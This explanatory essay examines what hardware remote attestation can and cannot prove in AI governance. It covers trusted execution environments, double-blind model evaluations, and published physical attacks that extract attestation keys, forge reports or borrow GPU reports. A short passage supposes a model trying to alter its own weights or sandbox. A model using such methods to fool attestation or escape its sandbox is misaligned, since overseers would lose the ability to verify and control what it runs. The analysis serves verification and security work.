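# Common Overclaims About Remote Attestation in AI Governance

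## How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a computing device sends signed evidence about its hardware and loaded software to a party elsewhere, who checks it. Many of its uses have nothing to do with AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the general design, gives two examples: a bank can refuse to deal with a system that it does not know to be in a good state, and a hospital can withhold patient records from such a system.

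AI governance covers the laws, treaties and company rules meant to keep the development and use of AI within bounds. People who work on it are interested in attestation because it might let an outsider check which software runs in a data centre without reading users' conversations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this appeal and many obstacles. An overclaim is a claim that rests on attestation but is stronger than the signed evidence and any accompanying evidence can support. To spot one, it helps to know what the device signs and what the checking party must assume in order to rely on the signature.

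### The parties

Suppose an AI company rents machines in a data centre and promises customers that every answer from its chatbot passes through a safety filter. The company is the prover, the party being checked. A customer or regulator who wants to check the promise is the verifier. The cloud provider that owns and runs the machines is the host. The chip vendor, such as AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, made the processor and vouches for it. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, an AI company with its own data centre is both prover and host, so the party being checked also has physical possession of the hardware.

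A verifier cannot establish what software a machine is running by asking the machine. The prover or the host controls the program that answers, and an altered program can send the same reply as the original. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares this kind of self-report to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder, by contrast, is built and sealed by someone other than the operator. Visiting the data centre is of limited help, because a server looks the same whatever it runs, and the operator can load something else once the visitor has gone.

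Attestation starts from a part of the chip that the host's software should not be able to rewrite. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operator's software. In ordinary cloud computing, the host runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. The hypervisor can read the memory of each one. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, and the chip encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Confidential computing is the general name for running work inside TEEs to protect data while it is in use.

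Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture, RFC 9334, for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Later documents borrow the architecture's vocabulary, in which the device is the Attester, its signed message is Evidence, and the vendor's certificate is an Endorsement. A Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party decides what to do with the result.

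The party that checks the evidence is often also the party that relies on the result, but not always. Cohere, an AI company that sells encrypted access to its models, describes both arrangements in its *Remote Attestation* documentation. On AMD machines, software on the customer's premises checks the evidence from the CPU. On Intel machines, a service that Intel runs checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's software then accepts. The customer therefore relies on Intel both as the maker of the chip and as the operator of the checking service.

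### What the chip records

In remote attestation, the hardware records a cryptographic hash of software and settings, called a measurement. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

A computer starts in stages: firmware first, then the operating system's kernel, then the application. To cover all of them with one value, the hardware keeps a register R and extends it as each component c loads:

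Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each stage measures the next before starting it. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious component that loads third cannot undo its own measurement.

AMD's confidential virtual machines work similarly. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial contents, and the chip's firmware adds each piece to a running digest as it is loaded. The firmware finalizes the digest before the virtual machine first runs. The software's designers decide how much the digest covers. Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines, hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, two file systems and the file that lists the application's containers.

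A toy example shows the effect of changing one line of a program. Hashes are numbers below 997, and the register starts at 0. Each component updates the register to the remainder when 31 times its old value, plus the component's hash, is divided by 997. One line of the program withholds any answer the safety filter has flagged. Deleting that line changes the program's hash from 333 to 702.

| Component loaded | Its hash | Register, original program | Register, altered program |
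|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 590 | 245 | 245 |
| Program | 333, or 702 after the change | 949 | 321 |

A verifier who expects 949 and receives 321 rejects the machine. The loading order also matters. If the kernel were loaded before the firmware, the original program would end at 682. This toy example is easy to cheat because about one program in 997 gives the right answer by chance. The measurement in a real AMD report is 48 bytes long, according to Debian's *abi.go*, a source file for software that reads such reports. It has about 10¹¹⁵ possible values.

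Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of this example in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers, inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and then changed one line of its code. The measurement failed to match in all ten trials.

The expected value, 949 in the toy, is the reference value, which the verifier compares with the reported measurement. The comparison tests only whether the two are identical. If the reported value is 321, the verifier learns that something differs, but not whether it was a deleted safety check or a harmless bug fix. A match with 949 doesn't show that the original program was any good. Somebody else has to decide what counts as good, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this on their first page when they refer to systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

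### One attestation, step by step

An unsigned measurement would prove nothing, because anyone could make one up. The chip therefore signs the report containing the measurement with an attestation key, a secret key inside the chip that the vendor has certified. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that an AMD processor derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. Because the key depends on those versions, a chip running outdated firmware cannot sign as if it were up to date. AMD's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the certificate for the chip's key.

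The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random number, the nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. Software inside the confidential virtual machine passes the nonce to the chip, along with any data of its own that it wants in the report, and requests a signature.
3. The chip returns an attestation report, also known as a quote. The report carries the measurement m, the firmware versions v, the nonce n and the program's data d, under a signature s made with the attestation key k:

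   s = Sign(k; m, v, n, d)

4. The verifier checks that s is a valid signature, that the vendor's certificates vouch for the key, that v includes the latest security fixes, that n is the number it has just sent, and that m equals the reference value.

Real formats differ in detail. An AMD report has a single 512-bit field for data supplied by the virtual machine, so the nonce and the program's data must share it, usually as one hash of both. The report also includes the virtual machine's policy, one bit of which indicates whether the host may use debugging commands. Some of these commands decrypt the virtual machine's memory, so a careful verifier checks that the bit is off. The host can also turn off signing, in which case the report has zeroes in place of the signature. Attestation cannot force an unwilling host to produce evidence, so the verifier can only refuse to rely on a machine that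 produces none.

The nonce only shows when the report was signed. If the verifier sends the nonce at noon and receives the signed report two seconds later, the chip must have signed it within those two seconds, because nobody could have known the number before. But the virtual machine may have started in March, and AMD hardware measures its contents at launch. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report can be much older than its signature, and that a machine's state can change immediately after it signs.

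### Adding the GPU

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, extending the protected area beyond the CPU (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). These GPUs sign their own attestation reports.

A GPU report is not enough by itself. Intel's documentation for its checking service (Intel, 2026) states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because it depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to establish trust in it and manage the data that flows to it. The two devices exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both. Intel's service appraises the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA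 itself publishes. The service then returns a single token with both verdicts, covering up to eight GPUs. For each GPU, the sample token in Intel's documentation records whether the nonce matched, whether debugging was off, and whether NVIDIA recognises the firmware and driver versions. It has no entry for the program that the GPU runs or the model in its memory.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not show that the two devices work together, because a dishonest host could send reports from different racks. Secret Network links the reports by writing the GPU report's nonce into the data field of the CPU report. The verifier checks that the nonce matches in both, and the signature on the CPU report shows that the nonce came from inside the confidential virtual machine. This link depends on the software in that virtual machine, which has to request the report from the GPU it really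 uses. Gloria Z describes another approach at Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, where a small program runs first when the virtual machine boots, checks the attached GPUs, and adds the result to the record that the hardware signs.

### Binding an input and an output

So far the report concerns a machine's software and not anything that the software did. The data field makes the connection. Let x be a user's question and y the answer. The program computes

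d = H(x ‖ y)

and asks the chip to sign a report with d in it. A user who holds x, y and the report recomputes the hash and compares. Jin and colleagues built their guardrail system on this scheme, and it caught every forgery that they tried. When they altered the answer after the fact, the hash failed to match in 100 trials out of 100. When they altered a byte of the report, the signature failed in 100 out of 100. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking one took about five milliseconds, so a service could attach a report to every answer.

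Sokolov hashed a fresh nonce together with the output on an emulated security chip. The check rejected both an old report sent in reply to a new nonce and a forged output paired with a genuine report. Because the chip was emulated, the experiment shows only that the protocol's logic works.

The scheme depends on the measured program filling in the field itself, because AMD's firmware signs the 512 bits without interpreting them. The verifier knows that they are a hash of x and y only from reading the program's code, which computes that hash. A program that let its operator supply d would produce equally valid reports about answers it never gave. Sokolov notes that when a model chooses its words partly at random, the binding still shows which output went with which attested state, but a third party cannot confirm it by running the model again.

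The same field can hold a public encryption key. In Cohere's system, the virtual machine generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in its protected memory and puts the public one in the report. The customer's software encrypts each request with that public key. A host that intercepts the traffic can pass it on but cannot read it, as long as the TEE keeps the private key secret.

### What a valid report establishes

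Taken strictly, a valid report shows only that a holder of a key the vendor certified for a chip signed a particular message after the verifier chose the nonce. The message gives m as the measurement of a virtual machine, v as the versions of the chip's firmware, and d as data that came from inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's definition of attestation goes further, offering confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but the report has no field that records anyone's intentions.

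Most people want to conclude that software known to the verifier is running on the machine in question. That conclusion requires six more conditions, the platform premises. If one of them is false, the signature can still verify and the measurement can still match the reference value, so the verifier may see nothing wrong.

1. *Only genuine chips hold attestation keys.* This fails if somebody extracts a key from a chip, or if a copy leaks from the factory or the vendor. Whoever has the key can sign a report with any measurement at all, with no chip involved. Nor do all such keys originate in the silicon: AMD also offers cloud providers a signing key that it derives from a seed in its own keeping.

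2. *The chip measures honestly.* A flaw in the hardware or firmware can break this premise. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), a mathematical study of the messages between virtual machines and AMD's firmware, identifies a weakness in the design that an attacker can use to compromise the integrity of the report.

3. *The measurement covers everything that shapes behaviour.* It fails if the program acts differently according to a setting outside the hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system, and warns that feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can all matter. Model weights pose the same problem, since not every deployment measures them.

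4. *The verifier knows what software the hash stands for.* The premise fails if the prover publishes source code and a hash but nobody else can build the same binary from that code. A match then shows only that the machine runs whatever the prover hashed.

5. *The report is fresh and comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.* A host can defeat a verifier who checks the nonce and nothing else by forwarding it to an honest machine elsewhere and returning that machine's report as its own. Encrypting to a key inside the report, as Cohere does, blocks this trick.

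6. *Nothing important has changed since measurement.* It fails if the software loads new code, or an intruder takes it over, after the chip has recorded its state. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, describe current practice as overwhelmingly static: it checks a workload when it boots and assumes that the state persists. They propose to repeat the check at intervals, with evidence about the running kernel and programs.

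A verifier can check only some parts of an attestation itself. It can use a nonce to guard against stale reports and an attested key to guard against borrowed ones. It can rebuild the software from source to confirm what the hash represents, and read the source to see which outside settings and later changes the software allows. But it depends on the vendor to protect the keys and measure the software correctly, and few outsiders can inspect the vendor's chip designs and factories.

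## What attestation supports by itself and how claims outgrow it

If all six platform premises hold for a machine in the AI company's data centre, a verifier with a valid report can draw three conclusions. These are narrower than most claims about attestation, but one of them lets organisations that distrust each other work on the same computer.

### What follows from a valid report

*A genuine chip loaded the approved program.* The measurement equals the reference value, so the machine started with the software the verifier expected. The AI company can no longer promise a safety filter while running a version without one on that machine. "Approved" means only that somebody put the program's hash on a list. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) designs such a list for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications.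 The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric because applicants might otherwise write to please the model. It publishes a signed list of hashes covering the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. An auditor can later check that the agency used the rubric it had committed to, without seeing the rubric. Bicakci warns that an agency maintaining its own list has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent custodian.

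*This output came from this program on this input.* The program writes a hash of the input and output into the report's data field. The conclusion covers the input that reached the program, which may differ from the one somebody submitted. In Bicakci's design, software outside the TEE cleans each application before it reaches the model, because applicants can hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata. That software records hashes of the file before and after cleaning. To check whether the cleaning removed a paragraph that mattered, an auditor can repeat it on the original file, but must rely on the agency's ordinary logs to identify that file.

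*The owner of a secret released it only to an approved program.* Here the owner is also the verifier. The owner sends the secret only if the report passes every check, and encrypts it to the public key in the report, as Cohere's customers do with their requests. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices with an encrypted machine-learning model already on them and sends the decryption key only to devices that pass.

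This use of attestation gives the verifier leverage, because an unwilling host has nothing to run if the owner withholds the secret. But the check covers only the moment of release. A program that copied its inputs to an outside server would pass as long as its hash was on the list, so the owner has to read the code before approving it. The software must also wait for the check. Gloria Z points out that if a deployment loads weights or user data too early, the data is present for a period before any outside party has confirmed the machine's state.

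### Running a secret test on a secret model

The same procedure works with two owners. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains it with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a TEE with a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the report, then send their numbers.

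Safety testing of commercial AI models has a similar problem. The company doesn't want to hand over its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the tester wants to keep its questions private because they might end up in the company's training data and inflate later scores.

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted a solution. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic acted as model owner and the institute as question owner, but neither used real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The computation ran in a confidential container on Microsoft's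 cloud, on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the exchange.

Each side kept its asset on its own server and published a mock version in the same format with invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code against the mocks. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for using the assets, and could check the attestation, which covered the firmware, the virtual machine and the application. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services appraised the reports. Once both sides had approved, the assets travelled over an encrypted channel into the TEE and the test ran. The researcher who had proposed the test received the results, and the TEE shut down.

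The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 percent of the total. The rest was spent agreeing what to run. Participants found the technical detail heavy and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but not that the arrangement would keep secrets, because there were none to keep and the pilot did not include an attack. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the central goal, protecting both sides' real assets, was still unmet.

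The tests in *Double Blind Evals* did use real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute did the same with its own prompts. The tests ran on a machine in Google's cloud with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. In the full design, a company may black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

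Trask, Messing and colleagues report three ways the evaluations fell short of that design. Google's code used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or hold all of it to the list. Google publishes reference values for the operating system, but nobody else can rebuild it exactly because the build takes private signing keys as an input. And Google's own services sign and check the attestation report. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, but it knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. Its assurance that the prompts were hidden depended on Google as host, author of the uninspected code and operator of the checking service.

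Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the same work on Google DeepMind's blog in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. They write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private to their owners. The post links to the technical report but mentions none of the three shortfalls.

### What counts as an overclaim

The sentence on the blog is an overclaim, which here means a claim that is presented as resting on attestation but goes beyond what the report and the other stated evidence support. We can test a claim by assuming that the report is valid and everything stated alongside it is true, then asking whether the claim could still be false. If it could, and the possibility isn't negligible, like two programs sharing a hash by chance, then a premise is missing.

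A claim can be true and still be an overclaim if the evidence given for it is insufficient. Google may well have seen none of AVERI's prompts, for example. The remedy is to find more evidence or weaken the claim. Leaving out the premises about the platform is a mild and very common overclaim, though a technical document that lists them once does not have to repeat them in every paragraph.

A forged report is a different problem. Suppose a thief extracts an attestation key and uses it to sign a report giving the measurement as 949, the value for the original program in the toy example, while the machine runs the altered one. A verifier who concludes that the machine loaded the original program has reasoned correctly from false evidence. The vendor has to revoke the key, and rewording the conclusion would not fix the problem.

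Stating a conclusion together with its conditions is also not an overclaim. "If AMD has kept its keys secret and its firmware measures honestly, this machine loaded program 949" remains correct even if somebody later finds a leaked key. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes such a condition when it recommends confidential computing on untrusted clouds "as long as the vendor of the secure hardware is trusted". A conditional claim is correct but uninformative if its condition assumes the conclusion, as in "Provided the model is safe, attestation shows that it is safe".

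Forecasts about future hardware need yet another kind of evidence. A prediction that chips will one day sign a count of their own operations may be wrong, but it is about engineering and doesn't rest on any existing attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This would require a system that keeps measuring and acts on the result. The idea is fair as speculation, but it would be an overclaim about a machine that only measures at launch.

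### Five ways a claim grows

Most overclaims start from something that attestation does support and then widen it.

Passing attestation shows that a server's answers come from the audited model only if the measured program also checks the weights. This requirement is easy to miss, even for specialists. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, an introductory talk, Mike Bursell, executive director of an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, proposes embedding the signed certificate from a training run in the program that later serves the model. He concludes that users can then trace answers back to the training data. But anyone can copy a certificate into any program. Users can trace answers this way only if the training program puts a hash of the finished weights in its report and the serving program refuses weights with a different hash.

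Attestation covers one moment, so a machine's attestation on Monday doesn't show that it ran approved code all week. *Double Blind Evals* gives an example in which the approved software includes a remote login service, so an administrator can log in and change the code after the signed hash has gone out. The remedy is to build the system without a login service, keyboard or screen. Even then, a claim about the whole week depends on the verifier's reading of the code, the absence of exploitable bugs in it, and some way to notice a restart.

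**From one machine to all machines.** Valid attestation reports don't show that a company runs only approved software, because the company chooses which machines send reports. Gloria Z notes that even a computer that has just attested can start a second confidential virtual machine with different software, and that neither virtual machine can see into the other. To make a claim about the whole company, a verifier needs another source for how many chips the company has and what each one is doing.

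**From "this code ran" to "this code is good".** Running a scoring model in an attested TEE does not make its scores fair. Bicakci argues that a badly trained model, applied consistently, gives poor evaluations that pass every check, and that a rubric favouring one style of proposal will keep favouring it. Even if the attested program is a safety benchmark, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, attestation supports the score but not the quality of the questions.

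**From a weak adversary to a strong one.** The fact that banks trust confidential computing with customer data doesn't show that a treaty can rely on it, because a treaty faces a stronger adversary. The usual adversary in confidential computing is a cloud operator who might cut corners for money. In a treaty it is a state that may own the building, have influence over the chip vendor and have an intelligence service, so physical attacks that a commercial host would hardly risk have to be expected.

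A short sentence can combine all five overclaims. Someone who says "The laboratory's servers pass attestation, so it is not training a dangerous model" draws conclusions about a model from evidence about software, about a continuing activity from a report, about all the servers from some of them, and about danger from identity. If the laboratory belongs to a state, the speaker also relies on protections built for commercial disputes to hold against a government.

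### One word with two meanings

Outside computer security, an attestation is a formal statement in which a person or organisation vouches for something, as when a company officer attests that the accounts are accurate. Bursell remarks that the word is "used quite loosely" in computing too, and specifies that he means hardware attestation.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in the American research organisation's AI security guide, mixes two kinds of attestation. It first describes TEEs as attested, hardware-based environments. It then defines attestation as "technical assurances about relevant properties of a system", giving a model's performance, fairness, robustness and transparency as examples. It cites a company that sells AI governance software, whose attestations document approved uses and feed annual model reviews. The definition fits those documents,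 but the page also lists governance platforms alongside AMD's and Intel's TEE technology without distinguishing them. A reader could easily conclude that an attested TEE provides assurance that the model running in it is fair, although a TEE's attestation report has no entry for fairness.

The two meanings can legitimately be combined. A program that measures a model's fairness on a set of test cases can run in a TEE, and the hardware can sign the result. The signature then supports the claim that this program produced this number, but it is up to the test's designers to show that the number captures fairness.

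Even writers who clearly mean hardware attestation differ in how much they claim for it. Bicakci writes that when the signature, the measurement and the nonce all check out, the verifier has evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. Bicakci adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, on how current the list of approved hashes is, and on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. Elsewhere the wording is less careful, and Bicakci calls the integrity of an output "unconditionally guaranteed" in a sentence that then gives a condition, but a reader of the whole article learns what the evidence depends on.

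Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) go further in *AI Identity*, a survey of ways to identify AI agents. They write that a verifier can obtain cryptographic proof that an agent is running "specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment". They guard well against one way of overextending this claim, explaining that a TEE will faithfully run whatever code it receives, including an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked, and that code integrity does not establish intent. But they leave out the conditions on the platform. The main difficulty is the word "uncompromised", because it asserts premises about the platform that the verifier has to assume before relying on the signature at all.

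Vendors use similar language. Tinfoil (2026) advertises a "clean room" for AI audits in which both parties get "cryptographic proof of exactly what ran". This is a fair summary if the platform premises hold and the program cannot change after launch. Without those premises, a signature cannot prove exactly what ran.

### Trust moves to the vendor

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A customer who once had to take the AI company's word for its software must now rely on the chip vendor, on whoever checks the report and on whoever supplied the reference values. A verifier can replace some of these parties. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that the 2024 pilot did not strictly require trust in Microsoft's or NVIDIA's checking services, because anyone could run such a service. A replacement service would still depend on AMD and NVIDIA,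 which certify the chips' keys.

Moving trust can still be a large gain. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a host who wanted to cheat would need the chip vendor's help, and that many users can reasonably think such collusion unlikely. They add that the vendor's closed firmware is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to single out a victim. However, a host with physical access may be able to attack the hardware without the vendor's help. Identical firmware also does not prevent targeted misuse of keys, because whoever controls a key can forge a report for a single victim.

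For AI governance, much depends on who the vendor is. Gloria Z doubts that treaty partners would accept relying only on vendors based in one country, and Bicakci suggests using TEEs from more than one vendor when the stakes are high. Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a hidden compromise at 5 percent for each of two vendors, independently. If the same computation must run on both vendors' chips with valid reports from each, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or a quarter of one percent. But using two vendors makes secrecy worse, because data that sits on both machines is exposed if either vendor is compromised, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful for AMD and Intel, since both are American companies subject to the same government.

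### The opposite mistake

Some people go the other way and dismiss attestation altogether. Gloria Z gives their slogan as "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel". SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single application instead of a whole virtual machine, and researchers did break it, for instance by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. But the slogan's conclusion follows only if evidence from hardware that has ever been broken is worthless. That is hard to defend, because vendors could patch the flaws in question and a verifier can refuse chips without the patch. Without attestation, customers often have to trust the operator, who can easily swap the program, whereas an operator whose customers check attestation needs a working attack on a current chip or a gap in what the software measures.

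Such gaps are common, and designers can usually close them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used a setting in those files to make the system load malicious code at start-up, and the attestation report would have looked normal. The flaw came from the designers' choice of what to measure, not from the chip. Trail of Bits also describes the fixes.

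The dismissal is more convincing in some settings than others. A business that fears a dishonest administrator at its cloud provider gains a good deal from attestation, even on hardware with a history of patched flaws. A government that needs to detect a single violation by a well-funded state, on chips that state possesses, gains much less. Gloria Z regards most of the security problems as fixable with sustained work, but finds no settled answer to the vendors' control over the keys or to the problem of detecting undeclared computation.

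## The claim that attestation keeps data secret from the host

Most customers buy confidential computing to use somebody else's machine without letting its owner see their data. Sellers describe this benefit broadly, and some say it holds even against a person with physical access to the server. The chip vendors' technical documents exclude attacks by such a person from the guarantee.

### What companies promise

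NVIDIA wrote in a 2023 blog post, *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, that a TEE blocks access by the hypervisor, the cloud provider "or anyone with physical access to the servers". It made the same promise to software firms that install their models in customers' own buildings. Its current product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, offers protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". However, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which is written for engineers, lists side channels (indirect clues such as timing) and physical attack among the things that confidential computing does not protect against.

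Meta uses TEEs for Private Processing, the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited. The system lets an AI model summarise a user's private messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". It cites an industry definition under which a TEE can shut out people with physical access to the hardware, but adds that the actual guarantees vary. Later, it lists physical attacks on Meta's servers as a threat and concedes that defending against them is complex. One defence is to encrypt the virtual machine's data in the server's main memory "such that DRAM cannot be inspected". Meta last revised the paper in October 2026, a year after researchers had taken keys from encrypted DRAM on Intel and AMD servers.

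*Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, contains a line that makes Anthropic's position easy to misread, "The TEE includes protections against physical attacks". The line is one of RAND's requirements for protecting model weights from the most capable attackers, and it doesn't describe any hardware on sale. Elsewhere, the paper includes attacks through physical access among the risks inherent in the technology.

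Schnabl and colleagues write in *Attestable Audits* that memory encryption thwarts "even physical attacks". They assume the hardware vendor is trusted, but that does not justify the claim, because an honest vendor does not stop whoever holds the machine from attacking it.

Cohere is more careful. Its *Security Model* lists what the company's encrypted service does not fully prevent, including side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, and observation of the timing and size of messages.

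### The reasoning behind the promise

Someone who infers secrecy from an attestation report reasons roughly like this:

1. The report is valid, so the machine loaded the approved code.
2. The approved code gives nothing away to the host.
3. The hardware stops the host from reading the code's memory.
4. So the host learns nothing about the data.

The attestation report supports only the first step, and only if the six platform premises hold. The second step requires someone to read the code. The third depends on the chip's design, which the platform premises don't cover because they concern which software is running and where. A machine could run exactly the approved program and sign truthful reports about it while its owner read the contents of its memory.

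### Three physical attacks

By the end of October 2025, two groups of researchers had published three attacks on server TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. A host has the physical access to the server that all three need, and the control of its operating system that TEE.fail also needs.

WireTap and Battering RAM broke SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap's hardware cost under $1,000 and that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used the key to forge reports that Intel's own verification library accepted. With one forged report, they joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep its users' data private,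 and received the secret seed that its members share.

The WireTap team then extended their work to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and summarised the results in a conference poster, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The team also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

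The researchers extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine in "UpToDate" status, meaning that Intel's service classified it as fully patched. With such a key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. This showed that the hypothetical forgery from the previous section is possible in practice.

The researchers defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its chip, by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A user of that chat service could have checked both the CPU and GPU reports and still had no secrecy. Linking the two reports, as Secret Network does, would not have helped, because anyone with a stolen CPU key can write any GPU nonce into the CPU report.

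The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted a signing key that belonged to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, on a processor with a feature that AMD had added to block earlier attacks of this kind. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Some summaries overstate the result. For example, a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists TEE.fail as extracting attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, while the researchers' own website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), mentions attestation keys only "in some cases". The narrower result is still a serious problem for a customer who wants secrecy, since a program's own key may be what protects the customer's connection.

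The attacks defeat the argument in different places:

| Result | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Forged SGX and TDX reports, signed with extracted keys | Platform premise 1: only genuine chips hold attestation keys |
| A GPU report borrowed from another computer | Platform premise 5: the report comes from the machine at the other end |
| A secret read out of an approved program on a genuine chip | No platform premise. Step 3 of the argument fails |

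The last row comes from a second attack on Secret Network. Chuang and colleagues read a private key out of the genuine, approved program and used it to obtain the network's master key. They could have entered the network with a forged report, as they had before, but this time the attestation was accurate throughout. Better protection for attestation keys would therefore stop forged reports but would not restore secrecy.

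### How the vendors replied

Intel said the new research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data while programs were running, and says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. It refers readers to an earlier technical paper on SEV-SNP that lists the exclusion. NVIDIA's technical documentation also excludes physical attacks.

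The vendors cannot easily fix the problem in existing chips. Chuang and colleagues trace it to deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data stored in the same place always has the same encrypted form. Earlier versions of SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel adopted the weaker encryption to raise that limit to a terabyte, and has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

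The researchers had set up a bot that issued fake reports signed with a genuine, stolen key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that the bot's reports would fail, but verifiers had to fetch the new list. Intel warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used a stored copy of the old list. Revocation also works only on keys that somebody has reported. The researchers made theirs public, but a host who wanted to read customers' data would have reason to keep the theft secret.

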